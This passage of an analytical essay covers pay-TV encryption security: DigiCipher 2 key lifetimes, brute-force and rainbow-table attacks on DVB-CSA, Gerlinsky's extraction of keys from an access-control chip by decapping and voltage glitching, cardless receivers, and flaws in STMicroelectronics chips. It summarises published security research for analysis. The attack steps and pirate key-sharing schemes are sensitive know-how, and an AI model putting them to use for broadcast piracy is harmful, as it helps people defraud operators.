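| Working key, film channel | 300,000 | One channel | 133 milliseconds, or one second |
| Program key, film channel | 300,000 | One channel, through 648,000 working keys | Up to a day |
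| Category key | 1,000,000 | All 200 channels, through 6,000 program keys a month | Up to a month, or years if the operator neglects it |
| One box's seed keys | 1 | All 200 channels, through every category key sent to that box | Until the operator cuts off the box and then changes the category key |

In every case, any number of pirate receivers could use the key, because they all pick up the same broadcast. The category key opens all 200 channels even if the pirate took it from a box with the cheapest subscription. A genuine box checks which channels its owner has paid for, but a pirate's software can skip that check.

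The number of keys a leak exposes is a poor guide to the damage. A DVB service key, for example, typically lasts a few months. If the control words change every ten seconds, a service key that lasts 90 days protects 777,600 of them, not many more than the 648,000 working keys under a DigiCipher 2 program key. But leaking that service key opens 90 days of television, while leaking the program key opens only one day.

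Although seed keys belong to a single box, losing them is as serious as losing the category key. If the operator identifies the box, it can exclude that box the next time it sends a category key, but the pirate can keep using the current key until it changes. With monthly changes, that could take a month, or nearly two if the operator has already sent the next key, because each EMM has room for both. If an operator has not changed its category key for three years, cancelling the pirate's subscription may have no effect.

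A leaked category key could also let anyone who had recorded the scrambled broadcasts and their ECMs unscramble everything sent since the operator introduced the key.

### What fast changes achieve

A working key expires long before anyone could post it online, so a pirate who wants to sell access using working keys alone has to run a live service, with a server, a steady connection and a subscription that the operator may be able to trace. Pirates also need a live service when control words change every ten seconds, so the benefit of changing keys 75 times as often is less obvious.

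Gerlinsky listed the 133-millisecond interval among DigiCipher 2's strengths because it makes key sharing difficult. The number of messages is a bigger problem than the amount of data, since each customer needs only 7.5 keys of 56 bits, or 420 bits, a second. A server with 10,000 customers would send 1,000 messages a second if the key changed every ten seconds, but 75,000 at DigiCipher 2's rate, and each would have to arrive on time.

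A pirate could get round this by having customers' receivers store ten seconds of the scrambled programme before playing it. The server could then send 75 keys in one message, which would bring the rate back to 1,000 a second. Customers would see everything ten seconds late, but few would mind except during live sport.

Sharing is even easier for a pirate who has the program key. The counter is unencrypted, so each customer's receiver can read it from the broadcast and calculate the working keys itself. The pirate's server would need to send only one short key per channel per day. DigiCipher 2 made the program key hard to extract by keeping all its decrypted keys inside one chip, which probably did more to prevent sharing than the short interval between key changes.

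Fast changes also limit the time a pirate has to find each key by trying every possibility. To watch live, the pirate must find the key before it expires, or at least within whatever delay customers will accept. A pirate who only wants a recording can take longer but must start again for each new key. A two-hour film uses 720 control words if they change every ten seconds, and 54,000 working keys in DigiCipher 2.

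An attacker has more time to find keys higher up. Someone who found one working key would have the rest of the day to try to work back to the program key. From there, they could attack the category key, and would have a month or perhaps years to find it. Gerlinsky noted that DigiCipher 2 applies DES several times when it decrypts these keys, so each would be harder to find than a single 56-bit key. A designer should therefore give the longest-lived keys the most protection against guessing.

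### The Common Scrambling Algorithm's short keys

DVB systems depend on regular changes because their control words are short. The original Common Scrambling Algorithm (CSA) takes a 64-bit key, but Tews, Wälde and Weiner observed in *Breaking DVB-CSA* (2011) that many stations used only 48 bits of it. The fourth byte was the sum of the first three, and the eighth was the sum of the fifth, sixth and seventh, with only the last eight bits of each sum kept. An attacker can calculate these two bytes from the other six, which leaves 2<sup>48</sup> possible keys, about 281 trillion, instead of 2<sup>64</sup>. Tews and colleagues did not know whether the sums were part of the confidential specification or a response to export controls on encryption.

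Trying all 2<sup>48</sup> keys is feasible but slow. Daktylidis (2017), in *Brute-force Attacks on DVB-CSA1 using a low-cost FPGA-Cluster*, used 36 programmable chips and needed about an hour and a half per key. If the key changes every ten seconds, finding each one in time would take a machine 540 times as fast, or more than 19,000 of the same chips. Recording a two-hour film and decrypting it later would still take his machine 45 days. He concluded that live decryption by this method was beyond a casual attacker's means.

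Tews and colleagues found a faster way by doing most of the work in advance. It relies on padding, which broadcasters add to keep the video above a minimum data rate. Some packets contain nothing but zeros. CSA always turns the same contents into the same scrambled packet while the key stays the same, so these packets repeat. The attack has three steps:

1. Before the broadcast, the attacker calculates what a packet of zeros looks like under a large share of the possible keys, and stores the results in compressed tables.
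2. During the broadcast, the attacker looks for the scrambled packet that repeats most often and assumes that it contains only zeros.
3. The attacker looks up that packet in the tables to find the key.

The compressed tables, known as rainbow tables, arrange the keys in chains, with a fixed calculation leading from each key to the next. The table stores only the two ends of each chain. This takes far less storage, but the attacker has to recalculate part of a chain to look up a packet, which takes more time. With chains of 2,000 keys, Tews and colleagues estimated that six terabytes would cover 93% of all keys. A single graphics card of the time would need almost nine years to prepare the tables, so a hundred cards would need about a month.

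The more often the key changes, the more equipment the attacker needs during the broadcast. A lookup can require 4,000 random disk reads, and the researchers assumed that a hard disk could manage 100 a second. They calculated that an attacker would need six disks if the key changed every seven seconds and four if it changed every ten. By the same arithmetic, a CSA key that changed every 133 milliseconds would require 300 disks. Solid-state drives would reduce these numbers considerably, so an operator can't rely on slow disks to protect a short key.

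The researchers did not build the full tables. They tested a 100-gigabyte table that covered about 5.4% of the keys, and it recovered 1,057 of 23,419 randomly chosen keys, or 4.5%. This supports their calculations, but how often the full attack would recover a real channel's keys depends on what the channel is showing. An interview against a still background produces many packets of zeros, while an old, scratched film produces almost none. Changing keys more often would help here too, because the same packet would have less time to repeat.

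Keys that stay the same are much easier to attack. Some stations used a mode of CSA in which someone enters a key at the receiver by hand and leaves it there for a long time. Tews and colleagues estimated that an attacker with 120 gigabytes of tables would have a 92% chance of finding such a key within 30 minutes.

Tews and colleagues' preferred short-term defence was to send packets of zeros unscrambled, which removes the repeated packet the attacker looks for. Broadcasters could do this by changing only their own equipment. Using all 64 bits of the key would make the attack 65,536 times slower, but Tews and colleagues would not recommend it until someone had checked that existing receivers would accept such keys.

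### Moving to longer keys

DVB adopted a replacement, CSA3, in 2007. ETSI's *Support for use of the DVB Scrambling Algorithm version 3* (2014) specifies a 128-bit control word for it, which has 2<sup>80</sup> times as many possible values as a 48-bit one. This makes guessing the control word hopeless at any practical interval between changes. An operator would still want to change it often, because an attacker who steals a control word can use it until it changes, regardless of how many bits it has.

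The new algorithm needs only about 100,000 gates in the receiver's chip, but an operator can't add them to a chip already in a customer's home. Daktylidis wrote in 2017, ten years after DVB adopted CSA3, that it was not yet in significant use and that the original algorithm still dominated.

4K television gave operators a reason to switch to CSA3, since its viewers needed new receivers anyway. Cisco's *Live at ANGA COM Advancing Content Protection with DVB-CSA3 Encryption* said that all the major studios required 128-bit encryption for 4K programmes, and that VideoGuard boxes already in use could handle CSA3. Digital TV News' *Irdeto and Harmonic team up to support CSA3 scrambling* described a rival product for the same market. These announcements show that equipment was available, but a box that supports CSA3 may only ever receive channels scrambled with the older algorithm. Sisvel's *DVB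 CSA* offers licences for both CSA2 and CSA3, but that doesn't show how many channels use either. CSA3's present share of broadcasts is therefore uncertain, and it would be unsafe to assume that a given DVB channel uses 128-bit keys.

### What changing keys cannot do

No interval stops real-time sharing, because the pirate receives each new control word along with the paying subscribers, and customers' receivers can store the programme until the key reaches them. As with pairing keys, changing a key also achieves nothing if the pirate has the key that encrypts its replacement. Suppose a pirate has extracted the seed keys from a subscriber's DigiCipher 2 box and is publishing the category key. The operator could respond in three ways:

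- It changes every channel's program key. The new ones go out encrypted under the category key, so the pirate decrypts them as quickly as a subscriber's box does.
- It changes the category key for everyone. The pirate's box is still authorised, so the operator sends it the new one, and the seed keys decrypt it.
- It identifies the box and changes the category key for every other subscriber. The published key stops working, and the pirate has no way to decrypt the new one.

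Only the last of these responses works, and it depends on finding the box. If the pirate had obtained only the category key, the second response would have been enough.

These limits matter because attacks on broadcast encryption have generally targeted how keys reach the receiver and not the cipher, according to *SOK* (2020), a review of satellite security. Tews and colleagues said the same of every practical public attack on DVB they knew of before their own. Changing control words more often would have done little against such attacks, although how often operators changed the keys may partly explain the lack of attacks on the cipher.

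### The cost of changing keys

DigiCipher 2's working keys can change often while using very little bandwidth because the operator sends a counter instead of a new encrypted key. In Gerlinsky's captures, the counter message is 20 bytes long, including its error check. Even if each message took up a whole 188-byte packet, sending 7.5 a second would use about 11,000 bits a second per channel, less than 0.05% of a 27-megabit-per-second satellite signal.

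Changing the category key is much more expensive because the operator addresses every box separately. Gerlinsky's example of an EMM has four parts, which total about 620 bytes. The cable systems he studied sent these messages over a separate two-megabit channel, shared with the programme guide and software updates. The time needed to reach every box once depends on how much of that channel the operator can spare:

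| Boxes | Using the whole channel | Using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 41 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10 million | 7 hours | Nearly 3 days |

An operator with ten million boxes could easily change the category key every month using a tenth of the channel's bandwidth, though not every day. Bandwidth therefore does not explain why some operators kept the same key for years. They may have seen no reason to risk disrupting their customers' service while nobody was known to have broken the system.

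The risk is that a box misses a change. DigiCipher 2 reduces this risk by sending the next key before the current one expires, at three levels. The EMM can carry two category keys, and the broadcast contains ECMs for both the current program key and the next. For working keys, the chip holds an "even" key and an "odd" key and updates one while using the other. DVB receivers do the same with control words, and two bits in each packet's header indicate which one the descrambler should use.

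A box unplugged for longer than this overlap will have an old category key, and its owner will see no paid channels until the operator repeats the right EMM. In the larger system above, that could take nearly three days. Cable boxes have a second tuner that receives these messages whichever channel the customer is watching, but it can't receive them while the box has no power.

A longer overlap would reduce complaints but give a pirate's box more keys in advance. If an operator sent three months of category keys at once and then cut off a pirate's box, the pirate could keep watching for three months unless the operator scrapped those keys and sent new ones to everyone else.

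## Deciding whether secrets belong on a card or in the receiver

Changing keys achieves little once pirates know how to extract them from every device of one design. The operator then has to replace the hardware that holds the secrets, and a card costs much less to replace than a receiver. DirecTV paid just under $10 for each new card in 2002. TV Technology's *Cardless security comes of age for one-way broadcast* cites a 2012 Farncombe study that put the average cost of replacing a receiver at $25 or more. For ten million subscribers, that is just under $100 million for cards and at least $250 million for receivers.

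A card is cheap to replace because it is removable, but pirates can remove it too. Its contacts expose whatever passes between card and receiver, often in a published format. VideoCrypt cards, for example, used the ISO 7816 protocol, according to *Attacks on Pay-TV*. Pirates can also send altered cards by post. In 2009 Scientific American described black-market websites that sold ready-programmed cards for customers to plug into generic receivers.

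A receiver chip that both handles the keys and descrambles the programme has no such contacts. Anyone can buy a used receiver, so pirates can still take the chip to a laboratory, but they have to unsolder it first. Few customers would solder an altered chip into a receiver at home. The operator can't easily replace the chip either. Synamedia, which sells technology to pay-TV operators, argued in 2026 that replacing hardware in millions of homes is a decision about how to allocate capital, in a market where revenue is falling faster than subscriber numbers.

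### DigiCipher 2's access-control chip

DigiCipher 2's designers put all the secrets in the receiver. Each box had a single access-control chip, custom-made for the box's manufacturer, General Instrument. The chip received scrambled television from the tuner and sent it unscrambled to the video decoder. The box's main processor told the chip which channel to decrypt and passed it the EMMs, which were still encrypted. Gerlinsky recorded the traffic between the processor and the chip and found that the chip never sent out a key, so a pirate could not intercept keys there as one could at a card's contacts.

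The chip kept its seed keys and all the keys below them in memory that needed constant power, which a three-volt battery supplied when the box was unplugged. If the power failed even briefly, the chip lost its seed keys and could never read another EMM. This ruled out many of the attacks that work on a smart card, which must keep its keys in permanent memory.

Two other features protected the keys from software attacks. The chip locked up or reset if a program tried to read certain memory addresses in the middle of each key, so an attacker who tricked it into sending out its memory in address order would get only a few bytes of a key. The chip also ignored attempts to overwrite its seed keys, so a pirate could not turn a second genuine box into a copy of the first.

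The chip's program was in read-only memory, so pirates could not alter it permanently, as they had done with DirecTV's H card, but the operator could not update it either. If the chip failed, the operator's main recourse was to send out a card called TVpass for the upgrade slot. Operators never did this, though the designers had reserved one of the chip's eight software tasks for communicating with such a card.

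### What Gerlinsky recovered

Gerlinsky's attack had four stages:

1. **Reading the program.** He dissolved the chip's packaging in nitric acid, stripped away its upper layers with a rust remover from a hardware store, and photographed the 32 kilobytes of read-only memory. His software turned the photographs into bits, with 105 errors in 262,144, according to Gerlinsky's slides.
2. **Understanding it.** The processor turned out to be a 6502, the type used in the Apple II home computer, so he could run the program in a free simulator. This showed him how the chip handled its messages and gave him the fixed keys for free previews. The keys for paid channels were still in the battery-powered memory.
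3. **Taking control of the chip.** He sent the chip a message that contained a small program of his own, then lowered the supply voltage for an instant. The processor made a mistake and started running his program. The first success took some hours, but he could later repeat it in minutes or even seconds.
4. **Keeping the keys alive.** The voltage trick worked only on a chip he had removed from its box, and removing it normally erased the keys. He therefore lifted the battery and ground pins while the box was switched on, connected another battery, and only then unsoldered the chip. This worked on the first chip he tried.

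He could then read the box's seed keys and, if it had a current subscription, the category key that all subscribers' boxes shared.

To decrypt television without the chip, Gerlinsky also had to work out how the manufacturer had modified DES. A circuit flipped some bits of the working key before using it, in a different pattern for each of the 23 blocks in a packet. DirecTV's custom circuits had forced pirates to keep using genuine cards, but this one was simple enough to guess. Gerlinsky's software found all 23 patterns in a couple of days by trying combinations. He later noticed a regularity in the early results that would have cut the search to less than a second.

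He produced a program that did everything the access-control chip did, and it worked on both satellite and cable. He did most of the work over about two years, a few weeks at a time. Used boxes cost around $20 each, and he used up only five to seven chips before extracting keys from a live one. His microscope set-up cost far more than that, but he thought one costing $1,000 to $2,000, or even less, would have been good enough for a chip of that age.

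### From one broken box to large-scale piracy

The result shows that a pirate with one cheap subscription could have built a business on DigiCipher 2 by sending customers the category key each time the operator changed it. Customers would have needed a copy of the software and a suitable tuner, but no genuine chip.

It does not show that anyone did so. Gerlinsky described a working program, but reported no sales or pirate customers and said he had not heard from the cable provider. Unlike Gerlinsky, a commercial pirate would also have had to take out another subscription and unsolder another chip each time the operator traced and excluded the pirate's box.

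The result also doesn't show how hard the chip was to break when it was new. The chip was almost 20 years old, and Gerlinsky listed its age among its weaknesses, along with packaging that was easy to work with and poor protection against voltage changes. He added that strong protection against such attacks was relatively recent. A pirate in 1999 would have had the same weaknesses to exploit, but fewer tools.

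Better chips in newer boxes would not have solved the problem by themselves, because a pirate could choose a box with the original chip for as long as any such box had a subscription.

### The spread of cardless systems

DigiCipher 2 had no card from the start. Most other suppliers began with cards and later moved the card's functions into the receiver, which the industry calls cardless conditional access. Telephone companies that delivered television over their own broadband lines were early adopters. NAGRA traces their adoption to Kingston Interactive Television, which launched in Britain in 1999, and says most of these companies relied mainly or entirely on software. Their networks were closed to outsiders, and many carried little exclusive programming.

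Satellite operators faced a greater risk because anyone in range could pick up the signal. In Advanced Television's *Cardless way ahead?* (2009), Farncombe still preferred cards for one-way broadcasting. It warned of "perfect cloning", in which pirates copy a receiver's security so completely that the copy works exactly like the original.

By 2012, Farncombe considered cardless systems suitable for some one-way networks. Some of these belonged to operators with few customers or little exclusive programming, where pirates had less to gain. Others belonged to operators in countries with fast broadband, where a stronger card would make little difference because pirates could restream decrypted programmes without attacking the access system. In a survey for the study, 44% of operators called redistribution the biggest threat to revenue, and 65% expected it to be the biggest in five years (Farncombe,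 2012). Verimatrix, which sold cardless systems, commissioned the study.

Conax also changed its position, launching a cardless version in September 2013 after arguing for years that cardless security was not feasible. *Conax launches cardless security option* (Mann, 2013) reported that operators could mix cards and cardless receivers in one network and choose between them according to how much security each type of programme needed.

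Many newer cardless systems use a trusted execution environment, a part of the receiver chip where hardware keeps sensitive software separate from ordinary programs such as menus and apps. A pirate who takes over the menus should not be able to read the keys used inside this environment. The supplier can still update the software, unlike a fixed circuit. In 2016 NAGRA criticised this approach because such environments could not withstand the most advanced attacks on hardware. Its position has since become less clear. NAGRAVISION's *Cardless Solution*, an undated product page, says in one place that the system uses either NOCS, the company's own security circuit, or a trusted execution environment, and in another that NOCS is the foundation and the trusted execution environment is an optional addition.

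### How common they are now

NAGRAVISION claims more than 60 million cardless devices at over 65 television providers, and over 25 million subscribers with large satellite operators. Rethink TV's *Set Top Operating Systems Forecast 2025-2030* puts operator-supplied boxes at 920.7 million in 2025. NAGRAVISION's devices would be about 6.5% of that total, but this is not a market share, because its figure may include devices no longer in use and leaves out other suppliers' cardless boxes. No independent estimate of the cardless share in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

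The spread of cardless systems to larger operators is easier to establish. In 2016 NAGRA wrote that, with few exceptions, operators with cardless broadcast systems had fewer than 200,000 subscribers on average. If its current figures are even roughly right, large satellite operators now trust such systems too.

Cards remain on sale, however, and NAGRAVISION still recommends them as the "ultimate defense" for operators with large numbers of existing boxes. Its parent, Kudelski Group, reported that its security revenue continued to shift in 2025 from hardware, including smart cards, to software and services. That shift is only weak evidence of a move to cardless receivers, because the revenue also comes from products that protect online streaming.

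Cardless suppliers are also losing business, since fewer people need a new box of any kind. Verimatrix (2026) reported that its non-recurring revenue fell 42% in 2025, to $13.5 million. It blamed a lasting decline in royalties from new set-top boxes, and said delayed licence sales in Latin America had made the fall worse. An operator with a shrinking business may therefore keep its existing cards and receivers for years, even if it would choose a different design for a new network.

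### NAGRA's objections

NAGRA's most serious objection in 2016 was that if pirates broke the security of a receiver's chip, there might be no way to restore it. The chip descrambles the programme, so pirates who break it may be able to get what they need no matter how the keys reach it. NAGRA thought that even sending out smart cards would be very unlikely to help, and that in most cases the operator would have to replace the receivers.

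This is a strong argument for protecting the receiver chip but a weaker one for using cards, because an ordinary card sends its control words to that chip and so depends on its security too. The flaws in STMicroelectronics chips exposed a pairing key in a system that used cards.

NAGRA also warned that software updates would use too much bandwidth. An operator under attack might need one every few months, and NAGRA expected pirates to win eventually because each update took time to write, test and send. It gave no figures for the bandwidth, and the answer depends on whether every receiver can use the same update. Suppose an operator has ten million receivers of 30 models and sets aside one megabit a second:

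| Type of update | Size | Time to send once |
|---|---|---|
| One version for each model | 10 megabytes | 40 minutes |
| A different version for each receiver | 1 megabyte | About two and a half years |

Sending the individual updates would take more than a month, even if the operator devoted an entire 27-megabit satellite signal to them. NAGRA's objection is therefore convincing for systems that give each receiver different software, but much less so for systems that send every receiver the same program and keep the individual secrets in the chip.

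Its third objection was to white-box cryptography, which mixes a key into a program so thoroughly that someone who reads the program can't easily pick the key out. NAGRA quoted Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, who thought such methods might have limited uses, such as copyright protection, where a black market large enough to do damage would also be large enough to notice. But he added that the designer must plan for failure and make the software easy to replace. His advice supports NAGRA's criticism of systems that have no good way to recover, but not a general rejection of hidden keys in software.

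NAGRA was promoting its own product here, as it was when it argued against standard key ladders. Its white paper ended with a list of requirements that closely matched the cardless system it was selling. Digital TV Europe's *Securing the future of pay TV* repeated several of these requirements and referred readers to the white paper. NAGRA agreed that operators could safely do without cards if they chose the right replacement, so its dispute was with its competitors' cardless systems.

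### The case for going without cards

Suppliers of cardless security argued that putting everything in one chip removed the connection between card and receiver, which pirates were exploiting. According to Rambus, cards had become very secure by 2010, so attackers had turned to that connection instead.

Attackers of a cardless receiver have to work on the chip itself, for example by measuring its power use. TV Technology reported that Cryptography Research, which developed defences against such attacks, was cautiously optimistic that cardless systems would prove more secure than cards. It added that researchers had so far found a way round every defence in principle, though they, rather than pirates, had carried out most of the successful attacks. DigiCipher 2 supports both points. Its single chip left pirates without an easy connection to tap for many years, but a voltage attack eventually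 exposed its keys.

Farncombe addressed the problem of recovery by dividing the work inside the receiver. A secure processor would hold the secrets that differ between receivers, where they are hard to reach. The main processor, which the operator can update, would run the parts that are the same for everyone and may need changing, such as the handling of content keys. The operator can then send a shared update quickly, and a pirate who copies it still lacks the individual secrets. Cisco likewise described a cardless version of VideoGuard that used unique features of each chipset and could download new security functions before pirates broke the old ones. Cisco offered it for cable and internet-based networks, where the operator could also monitor receivers for signs of cloning.

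Verimatrix offered to replace a whole access system by download. One-way satellite operators could switch without replacing any receivers, according to its announcement in Digital TV News, *Verimatrix launches DVB ReAccess over-the-air CAS retrofit solution* (2025). Verimatrix acknowledged that doing this without reducing security is usually very hard, because the most secure systems are closely tied to the chip's hardware. It made up for this partly with white-box cryptography. An audit by the consultancy Cartesian found the product's security comparable to that of the best software systems, which leaves open how it compares with systems that rely on hardware.

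### Keeping a replaceable part in reserve

An operator can also combine the two approaches by starting with a cardless receiver that has an empty card slot. Farncombe recommended this so that an operator whose receivers were cloned could post cards to its customers. At the prices above, this would save at least $15 per receiver. If the chance of such an attack during the receiver's life were one in five, a slot costing up to about $3 would be worth including.

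How much a card would help depends on what the pirates had broken. If they had learned how to calculate control words in a cloned receiver, the operator could move that calculation to the new card and the clones would stop working. If they could read control words from the receiver's descrambler, they could subscribe, insert the new card and keep sharing them. For the second case, NAGRA proposed moving the descrambling itself to the card. It said in 2016 no other supplier offered this.

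The options differ in how much a pirate can learn before the operator needs them:

| Reserve | How the operator uses it | What pirates can study beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Empty card slot | Posts cards that calculate the control words | Only the slot |
| Card that also descrambles | Posts cards and bypasses the receiver's descrambler | The slot and the rerouting, but not the card |
| Second processor on an existing card | Sends a special activation signal | The whole processor |
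| Unused cipher settings in the receiver chip | Switches them on in the broadcast | The whole circuit |
| New access software | Sends it by satellite or cable | Nothing until the broadcast |

*Dual chip smart card and method for using same* (Siegel, 2005), a DirecTV patent, describes a card with a main processor for normal work and a second one as a backup for emergencies. The operator could switch to the backup immediately and use it temporarily, presumably while preparing new cards. But every subscriber would already have the backup at home, including those who wanted to break it.

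DigiCipher 2's chip had a second way of modifying DES, with 255 settings that Gerlinsky never saw in use. He presumed that operators were saving them to use against pirate devices. He worked out all 255 by controlling the chip and comparing its results with ordinary DES, so switching them on would not have stopped his software. A TVpass card would have been harder to prepare for, because operators had never issued one, but the newer boxes no longer had a slot for it.

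## Testing whether the chip keeps its secrets

Strong pairing and cardless security both depend on a receiver chip that the operator did not make and cannot easily replace. The operator therefore needs to know, before buying receivers, whether the rest of the device can read the chip's keys. The best-documented failure of such testing involves STMicroelectronics (ST), a French-Italian company that was one of the largest makers of receiver chips.

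### Four receivers in Poland

Security Explorations, a Polish research company led by Adam Gowdiak, investigated whether internet-connected receivers put their owners at risk. It tested four models that Advanced Digital Broadcast had built for ITI Neovision, the company behind the Polish satellite service "N". All four used Conax's chipset pairing.

In January 2012 Security Explorations announced 24 weaknesses in a digital satellite TV platform (*Digital satellite TV platform*, 2012). Three of them were in ST's chips, and those three were enough to defeat the pairing. The researchers recovered unencrypted control words from two chips, the STi7100 and the newer STi7111, and the pairing key itself from the STi7111. They also showed that a non-paying subscriber's receiver could use the shared signal and save the programme in high definition as an ordinary video file.

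They did this entirely through software. A pirate would not have needed to own the receiver, because a specially made web page could install hostile code on it. A paying customer's receiver could then have supplied control words to strangers without the customer knowing. The web company Onet, whose photo service the attack relied on, confirmed within a month that it had fixed its part of the problem.

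ITI Neovision and Advanced Digital Broadcast played down the findings. According to Security Explorations, their statements referred to "potential bugs" and tests in a controlled environment, and claimed that the research had proved Conax's immunity to illegal hacking. The last claim is defensible only in the narrow sense that the pairing key leaked from ST's chip rather than Conax's card. An operator that had bought pairing to stop control word sharing still lost that protection.

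The evidence that the attack worked is good. The researchers released their code in March 2013, so others could check it. ST also wrote to them twice in March 2012 to confirm details of the attack, which suggests it took the report seriously.

In 2018 Security Explorations tested a later receiver with an STi7111 chip, used by NC+, a Polish satellite service launched in 2013. The attacks from 2012 no longer worked on it, but the researchers found a new flaw that again exposed both the pairing key and the control words (Gowdiak, 2019, *Details of a vulnerability in STMicroelectronics' chipset*). The chip did not load each key in one indivisible step, so an attacker could learn parts of it.

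### Comparing the chip with ETSI's rules

Security Explorations compared the STi7111 with four of ETSI's requirements for key ladders and concluded that it violated three.

| ETSI's requirement | The STi7111, according to Security Explorations |
|---|---|
| The whole ladder is on one chip | Met |
| Software exchanges data with the ladder only through the specified inputs and outputs | Violated, because software on a second processor had other routes |
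| The main processor cannot read or write the ladder's keys | Met for the main processor, violated for the second one |
| Software can write a control word but not read it | Violated |

The second processor, SlimCORE, was a small one that ST used for specialised jobs in many of its chips, and in this one it handled cryptography. ST had blocked the main processor's access to the key registers but not SlimCORE's. The researchers could interfere with SlimCORE's program while the receiver was running, so someone who took over the ordinary software could also reach those registers through SlimCORE. The gap would have mattered less if SlimCORE had run only ST's own program.

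The other fault concerned what the chip could do with a key. A pairing key should only decrypt control words, but the STi7111's cryptographic circuit also accepted more general commands, some of which could use the pairing key in operations outside the ladder. Each command was legitimate by itself, but certain combinations revealed the key. ETSI's ban on ladders that can run at different lengths guards against a similar misuse of permitted operations.

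The researchers' count of three violations depends on how literally one reads the specification. ETSI wrote that the "main CPU" must have no access to the key registers, and the STi7111's main processor had none. The rule on inputs and outputs also refers only to "the CPU". One could therefore argue that the chip clearly broke only the rule against reading control words. The researchers' reading makes more engineering sense, because a key is no safer if a pirate has to read it through a different processor on the same chip. The wording still needs correcting, since a chip maker could comply with it and repeat ST's mistake.

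ST also designed the chip before ETSI published these rules. The STi7111's datasheet dates from 2007 and the specification from 2010. The comparison therefore shows what was wrong with the chip without showing that ST ignored a standard. Security Explorations accepted this but argued that ST should have protected its later chips.

The researchers could only guess at the cause. ST may have overlooked some dangerous combinations of commands, set the chip's security fuses wrongly, or wanted to use the chip's permanent secret for other purposes, such as encrypting the receiver's stored data. It may also have built the ladder out of general-purpose commands because this was more flexible than a fixed circuit. If so, other manufacturers could have made the same choice. Security Explorations named Broadcom, HiSilicon and ALi as makers whose chips might be open to similar attacks, but it reported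 no tests of their chips.

### Why certification missed the flaws

These receivers were supposed to have passed a testing process that Conax described as rigorous. Conax sent devices to independent laboratories and gave each device a security score from 0 to 9.

More than a year after reporting the flaws, the researchers complained in Security Explorations' *PoC code for digital SAT TV research released* (2013) that Conax had still not told them what score the receivers and chips had been given. They concluded that Conax's evaluation had missed serious vulnerabilities. That is the most likely explanation, but the laboratory could also have noticed a weakness and given a low score that Conax or the operator accepted, or it could have tested a version of the chip with different settings. The test reports would show which happened, but Conax did not publish them.

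ST may have explained part of the failure when it met Security Explorations in Paris on 13 February 2012. Four ST representatives attended, including the head of its security laboratory. By the researchers' account, ST indicated that its engineers had concentrated on physical attacks, such as voltage glitches and power measurements, and had not considered purely software attacks. ST has not confirmed this publicly. The account is plausible because pay-TV suppliers had spent years defending cards against attackers using needles and microscopes, and a card runs very little software that its owner can change.

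A test that concentrates on software can leave hardware weaknesses unexamined. *Methodology for the software evaluation of set-top box* (2014), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, covers the receiver's start-up process, updates, network services and programs. It excludes hardware attacks, the interception of secrets passing between components, and content protection that relies on the chip's hardware. Canal+, Orange and the access-system supplier Viaccess helped to write it, so people familiar with pay TV contributed to a methodology with these limits.

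If one laboratory attacked a chip physically and another tested the receiver's software under ANSSI's method, both could do their jobs well and still miss ST's flaws, which were in the hardware but could be reached through software. The first laboratory would not be looking for a software attack. ANSSI's method would require the second to check that the receiver used the chip correctly, but would let it trust the chip itself.

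ANSSI also limits testing time to 40 person-days for the receiver and ten more for its cryptography. Gowdiak's project took about a year and a half of work, not counting breaks. If one person did all of it, that is roughly 350 working days, or seven times ANSSI's limit. Security Explorations' *Digital satellite TV platform* describes the hardest part as figuring out how an undocumented cryptographic processor worked, including its instruction set.

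An official evaluator should not have to reverse engineer the design, because the manufacturer can hand over the documentation. ANSSI also asks for the receiver's unencrypted software and a development unit with debugging access and administrator rights. The evaluator can then start as an attacker who has already taken over the software, and use the available days to test what that attacker could do next. Fifty days may be enough for a well-documented design, but not for one the evaluator must reverse engineer first.

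A buyer can learn little from even a high score without seeing the report behind it. In January 2011, two of ALi's receiver chips gained "level 4" certification from Conax, which the company said met most of the industry's security demands, according to Advanced Television's *ALi's STB chipsets M3383 and M3603 deliver Conax chipset pairing* (2011). If that level is on the 0-to-9 scale, it is below the middle. ST's later "Liege" chips received Conax's highest level, according to Evertiq's *STMicro get security certification from Conax*. Neither announcement listed the attacks that the chips had withstood, so a buyer could not tell whether the laboratory had tried an attack like Gowdiak's.

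### How many chips had the flaws

When Security Explorations asked which chip models were vulnerable and which companies used them, ST replied on 17 January 2012 that it would not disclose confidential information. The researchers asked again in 2017 and 2018 without success. They also approached the official computer emergency teams of France, Italy and the United States. The French team referred them back to ST, the Italian team stopped replying, and the American team marked the case as resolved without explaining why.

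According to an ST presentation, the company had released 541 million decoder chips of this type by 2008. That figure is sometimes mistakenly cited as the number of vulnerable chips. Security Explorations said in *Security of SAT TV set-to-boxes and DVB chipsets (details released)* (2012) that it could not say how many of them were vulnerable. Ten months later, it nevertheless wrote that the flaws potentially affected 540 million.

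Their claims about the extent of the problem have very different levels of support:

| Claim | Basis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The STi7100 and STi7111 in the tested receivers were vulnerable | Working attacks, with published code | Established |
| Every version of the STi7111 was vulnerable | None; the researchers listed 24 versions and did not know which were affected | Unknown |
| Other ST chips of the same two generations were vulnerable | They share an architecture | Plausible, but untested |
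| All ST receiver chips released since 2012 or 2013 are broken | The 2018 flaw might defeat ST's repair of the earlier ones | Speculative |
| Bank cards, SIM cards or passports contain the same circuit | Chip makers often reuse and license circuits | Speculative |
| Companies that ignored the researchers' questions were probably affected | Their silence | Weak |

The last claim comes from a survey in February 2019. Security Explorations wrote to more than 20 operators, receiver manufacturers and access-system suppliers, mostly at their press addresses, and gave them two weeks to reply. DirecTV's owner, AT&T, replied that it did not use these chips. Irdeto said confidentiality agreements prevented it from answering, Arris sent a general statement about taking security seriously, and Verimatrix replied but gave no information. Most of the others did not answer. Their silence could equally mean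 that they had something to hide, had signed agreements like Irdeto's, or had nobody at their press offices who knew which chips they had used seven years earlier.

ST had one legitimate reason for secrecy, because pirates could have used a list of vulnerable models to choose which receivers to buy. It could still have told its customers privately, and may have done so. The researchers suspected that ST wanted to avoid liability for faulty products, but offered no direct evidence. They also stood to gain financially from their later work. They gave the manufacturers the 2012 findings for free, but at first offered the 2018 research only to paying customers. After finding no interest in it, they published the details in February 2019.

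Whatever ST's reasons, its silence meant that an operator that was not told could not know whether to restrict its premium channels, and the buyer of a new receiver could not tell whether it had a repaired chip.

### What could be repaired in customers' homes

Companies can often fix ordinary software quickly, as Onet showed. The flaws in ST's chips were harder to fix because they were at least partly in the silicon. Even so, when Security Explorations tested a receiver in 2018, someone had blocked the 2012 attacks on it. ST may have revised the chip or changed its fuse settings, or a software update may have closed the route to the chip. A revised chip would not have protected receivers already in people's homes.

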